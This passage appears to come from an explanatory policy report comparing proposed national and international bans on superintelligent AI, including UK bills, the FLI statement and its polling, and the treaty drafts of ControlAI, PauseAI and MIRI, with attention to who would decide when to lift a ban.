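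The government refused to back the bill before Sobel introduced it. It has said that a ban is not the right approach but has not explained its objections in detail. On the day of Sobel's speech, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. In October, ministers proposed a power to inspect and test AI companies, which may be one of these narrower measures.

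The refusal was consistent with the government's earlier position. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but pointed to rules that already apply to AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in July 2026 about plans for a "regulation for growth Bill" and described the AI Security Institute as the government's way of understanding what models can do.

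Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a broader but much milder law. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which he first introduced in November 2023, would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It would not ban superintelligence or require developers to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. In Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), Holmes called for legislation based on principles and outcomes. The authority could deal with everyday problems that Sobel's bill does not cover, such as biased recruitment software, but it could not stop a company from building the systems that Sobel fears. The bill lapsed with the 2024 election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no stage after its first reading. In June 2026 he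 was still asking ministers for their view of the case for a law covering all sectors (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

Sobel's bill was scheduled for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that it would go little further without government support. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule come after other bills on the few Fridays set aside for private members' bills, and if time runs out, a single MP can block one by calling out "object". It is unclear whether MPs debated Sobel's bill that day. It had not become law by December, and it will lapse at the end of the parliamentary session unless both Houses pass it first.

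By then the Prime Minister was describing the danger in similar terms to Sobel. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a tipping point, and that systems able to build better versions of themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The draft bill would make it a crime to work towards such systems, but Burnham instead called for an international agreement on four principles. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets them out: people must be able to detect when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good.

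Burnham wants the G20 to sign this agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in November 2027. The MPs and peers who wrote to him in September had also asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, but one that would prohibit superintelligence. His four principles include neither a ban nor a requirement for approval before training or release.

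## International campaigns and the question of who would lift a ban

A ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, so most campaigners also want an international one. Sobel's bill would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban, and Sanders and Casar's bill would make it US policy to seek one. Campaign groups have gone further and described what governments should agree to. Most of their proposals do not rule out legalising superintelligence one day, in which case somebody would have to decide when.

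### The two conditions in the superintelligence statement

The best-known call for a ban comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on superintelligence development, "not lifted before" there is both "strong public buy-in" and agreement among most scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The institute published the statement on 22 October 2025, with early signatories including Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)). By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

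The statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether either condition holds. It also leaves open whose scientists and whose public would count, and how large a majority would be enough. The words "not lifted before" make both conditions minimum requirements, so a government could keep the ban even after they were met.

A legislator who wanted to turn the sentence into an Act would have to choose among several readings:

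| Reading | Who would decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A vote in the legislature | Elected members | They might vote to lift the ban while scientists were still divided |
| A referendum | Voters | The US Constitution has no procedure for a national one |
| Opinion polls | Whoever chooses the question and the pass mark | Results change with the wording |
| An expert finding | The experts and whoever appoints them | It can't show that the public consents |

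An Act could combine these, for example by requiring a finding from a national academy of sciences and then a vote in each house. The ban would continue if either the academy or the legislature did nothing. But an Act that let a minister certify both conditions, without a vote by any elected body, would also fit the wording of the statement.

The organisers did not choose among these readings when they launched the statement. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that no AI developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK". He said the institute had asked, which suggests he regards polling as a measure of consent, though its poll covered only Americans. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement, wanted the public to have "a much stronger say" but did not explain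 how.

Other signatories interpreted the safety condition in different ways. Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A licensing law could also require them. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, said nobody should release such a technology until "developers and their funders know" that it cannot escape human control. Read literally, his condition would leave the judgement to the companies.

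The signatories Hardin names include several former office-holders, such as former Irish president Mary Robinson and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, but no serving legislators. Serving legislators have supported a ban most clearly in their own bills and letters, such as the letter that more than 70 MPs and peers sent to Burnham. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its case but said she could not act without public support.

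### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute released its statement alongside a poll of 2,000 US adults, which a research firm conducted online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (Bryson Gillette Insights' *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025)). Respondents read that "superhuman AI" means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that many researchers expect AI to progress from expert level to superhuman very quickly, possibly within months or weeks.

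The headline result was that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, but they disagreed about whether a ban should ever be lifted. About 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and the other 34% would accept it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. The launch announcement said all 64% wanted scientific agreement first, which misstates the view of the 30% who would never allow it.

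Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The remaining 95% include people who were unsure, and about 11% who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

Bryson Gillette Insights classed 16% of adults as "bought in", meaning they would allow development at normal commercial speed or faster. This figure would be a poor test of the statement's "public buy-in" for lifting a ban, because people who want proof of safety first count as not bought in, and they might change their answer once the proof existed. A legislature that relied on polls would have to commission a new one after scientists reached their consensus.

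The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% of survey respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development. About as many wanted rules like those for medicines, with extensive testing before deployment, which is the closest the survey came to asking about prior approval. A smaller majority, 64%, supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe.

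Respondents could support several approaches, including conflicting ones. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular option, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. The results are stronger evidence of widespread unease than of support for a particular law.

The survey asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations ranked first, followed by national regulatory agencies, independent scientific organisations and technology companies. About half of adults favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation. Respondents who knew least about AI's current abilities preferred the companies. No elected legislature was among the four leading answers, so the poll gives more support to lifting a ban through an expert finding or an agency's decision than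 through a vote in Congress. However, the question was about development in general, and people might answer differently if asked who should end a ban.

In an earlier poll on prior approval, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults on 14 April 2023 whether the government should regulate AI in a similar way to the FDA. It estimated that 70% of US adults would say yes and 21% no, with 9% unsure. It did not ask who should decide on approval.

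### ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI's international plan predates its British bill. In *A Narrow Path*, the group asked what response to the risk of extinction would solve the problem "for at least 20 years" without one country imposing it on the rest. The plan has three phases. Governments would first halt work on the most powerful models, then build an international oversight system that can survive rivalry between states. In the last phase, called "Flourishing", researchers would develop the science and engineering needed for "transformative AI under human control".

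The 20 years are a target for how long the protection should last, not a test of whether it is safe to stop. During the last phase, somebody would have to judge whether the new science kept AI under human control, and whoever did so would in effect decide what people could build.

In an earlier treaty proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium based partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. They also discussed a related idea that hints at who might lift a ban: governments would restrict "godlike AI" until "experts and policymakers are confident" that people can develop it safely. "Policymakers" could mean ministers, officials or members of parliament.

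For the national part of the system, ControlAI's briefs for governments propose that each country's AI safety institute become a regulator. It would license developers whose models exceed set levels of computation or general intelligence, and enforce bans on dangerous capabilities, such as a system copying itself without permission. This general plan resembles ControlAI's 2025 licensing plan for Britain, which set the training threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

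The legislature's role in ControlAI's proposals depends on the country. In its American brief, ControlAI suggests a commission whose members the President would nominate and the Senate would confirm, with staggered terms and a near-equal split between the parties. Senators would help choose the people who grant licences but would not vote on the licences themselves. In Britain, ControlAI says, the regulator would sit under a government department. Under ControlAI's 2026 bill for Britain, only Parliament could lift the ban on superintelligence, which would put that decision much closer to elected politicians.

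### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI wants an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve both training and deployment. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) suggests requiring approval for training models from about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A model of that size can run on an ordinary laptop, so the agency would have to process a very large number of applications.

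A stricter rule would cover general-purpose models that pass any one of three limits:

- more than 10¹² parameters
- more than 10²⁵ operations in training
- capabilities expected to exceed those of GPT-4

Developers could train these models only if someone could guarantee their safety. PauseAI describes them as systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took twice the stated amount of computation. In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison with a score above 86% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A test score is easier to measure, though it is also easy to game.

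PauseAI urges individual countries, and California in particular, to pause immediately, and a legislature that did so could end its own pause. Once a treaty was in force, the international agency would decide whether to lift the ban. The proposal contains no separate system of national licences. PauseAI accepts that researchers may never find a way to control frontier AI systems, and in that case it would want the ban to be permanent.

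The proposal would require "strong democratic control" over even a safe system, because PauseAI considers superintelligence too powerful for one company or country. The 2024 version did not name a body to exercise this control. By April 2026, the group had partly addressed this by proposing that a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system (PauseAI (2026)). The countries could object to the deployment itself, the system's instructions, or the values built into it.

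This resembles a disapproval rule among governments, because the deployment could go ahead unless a large enough coalition of countries opposed it. A parliament could try to instruct its government how to vote, but the country would hold the veto, and in most countries ministers conduct foreign policy.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, argued in *Pause World* that a treaty overseen by a body like the United Nations would bring in democratic oversight indirectly, through the body's democratic members. In her view, even a treaty between only the United States and China would represent more of the world's people than the present situation, in which a few companies make the decision by themselves. Either treaty would move the decision further from voters than a national ban that only an elected legislature can lift.

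### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

MIRI has published the most detailed text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence by the danger it poses, as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test for that safely, the draft relies mainly on limits on computation:

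| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The draft's upper limit on training compute is a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. It is low to allow for better algorithms, and because nobody knows what amount would be dangerous. People could keep using existing models. The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, and would require owners of more than about 16 top-end AI chips to keep them in monitored sites.

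For a training run in the middle band, the developer's government must report the plan to an international technical body and give the body's staff access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing at the training site. The draft sets no deadline for their decision, so the run remains forbidden if they do nothing. A British laboratory would need both approvals even if Parliament had voted to fund its work.

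An Executive Council would govern the agreement, acting only by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could admit others. The technical body could change the compute thresholds, but any council member could veto a change. The wording suggests that an ordinary change would stand if neither government objected. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

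Lifting the ban on superintelligence itself would require an amendment, which would take effect once the Executive Council agreed to it. At first, the American and Chinese governments could therefore permit superintelligence for the whole coalition. Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to follow their advice.

Scher and colleagues suggest that, before the ban is lifted, there should be a research field with years of success in making AI systems behave as intended, a consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to build the technology cautiously. They leave the details open to debate, and the article on amendments legally requires none of these. The two governments could therefore agree to lift the ban while most scientists still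 thought doing so was unsafe.

The authors acknowledge that governments could abuse central control of chips and monitoring of researchers. They reply that the present path is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in charge of it with little public oversight. Two governments are more accountable, though only one of them answers to a freely elected legislature.

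### What a national legislature could still do under a treaty

The American President could join such an agreement as a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The MIRI draft gives national legislatures no role in later amendments, but the Senate could attach a condition to its consent, such as requiring another vote before any President agrees to lift the ban.

National bans could also outlast the international ban. The draft obliges each member to prohibit superintelligence within its borders, which most countries would do by statute. Suppose Parliament had passed Sobel's bill and Britain had then joined the agreement. If the United States and China later lifted the international ban, building superintelligence in Britain would still be a crime until Parliament changed the law. If Parliament had instead banned "whatever the agreement prohibits", the British ban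 would end when the international one did.

A national legislature could keep a stricter rule than the coalition's, but it would have far less freedom to permit superintelligence early. Its country would have to give 12 months' notice of withdrawal, then surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its most important chip-making equipment. If it still tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes.

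### Conditions that nobody can meet, or that governments can declare met

Treaty drafters have little precedent for deciding when to lift a ban. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight agreements or groups of agreements on weapons and the environment, and found none that set criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover members that want to leave early.

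Critics of a ban like the one in the superintelligence statement can object that the conditions for lifting it would never be met. Finke expects that American and Chinese experts surveyed today would give many contradictory answers, with no clear majority on what the risks are or how to address them. If lifting the ban required a consensus, a determined minority of scientists could keep it in force while the world went without the benefits.

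PauseAI accepts this outcome if the technology cannot be made safe. The MIRI authors argue that governments should prepare for a halt lasting decades, which leaders could still shorten, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Finke thinks experts' beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. A law could also define "broad" consensus as less than unanimity, such as agreement among three-quarters of a named panel.

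A very long ban would become harder to enforce, a problem that these replies do not remove. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to a third of its previous level. At that rate it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years, and inspectors could no longer find dangerous projects by looking for large data centres. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason, but they admit that governments may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement.

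The opposite objection is that a government could declare the conditions met whenever it wanted. Finke points out that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose, while opponents of AI might try to keep the restrictions after they stopped being useful. An expert council could resist some of this pressure, but governments might refuse to join if outsiders could overrule their view of the risk.

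MIRI's proposal would require rival governments to agree before relaxing the rules. The United States could not relax them alone to please its companies, because China would have to consent, and China would likewise need US consent. This is a safeguard when the two governments distrust each other. It would fail if both came to want superintelligence for the same reasons, such as economic growth or military power over everyone else.

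*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would instead allow development by default. Developers above a compute threshold could continue under strict oversight unless a network of national AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable and ordered a pause. This would avoid a ban that nobody can lift, but the institutes would have to recognise the danger in time.

Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions. Restrictions would apply for five years, during which a new international organisation would propose tests covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The member governments would have to accept those tests. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Because an extension also needs agreement, a government could apparently make the restrictions lapse by refusing both the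 tests and the extension.
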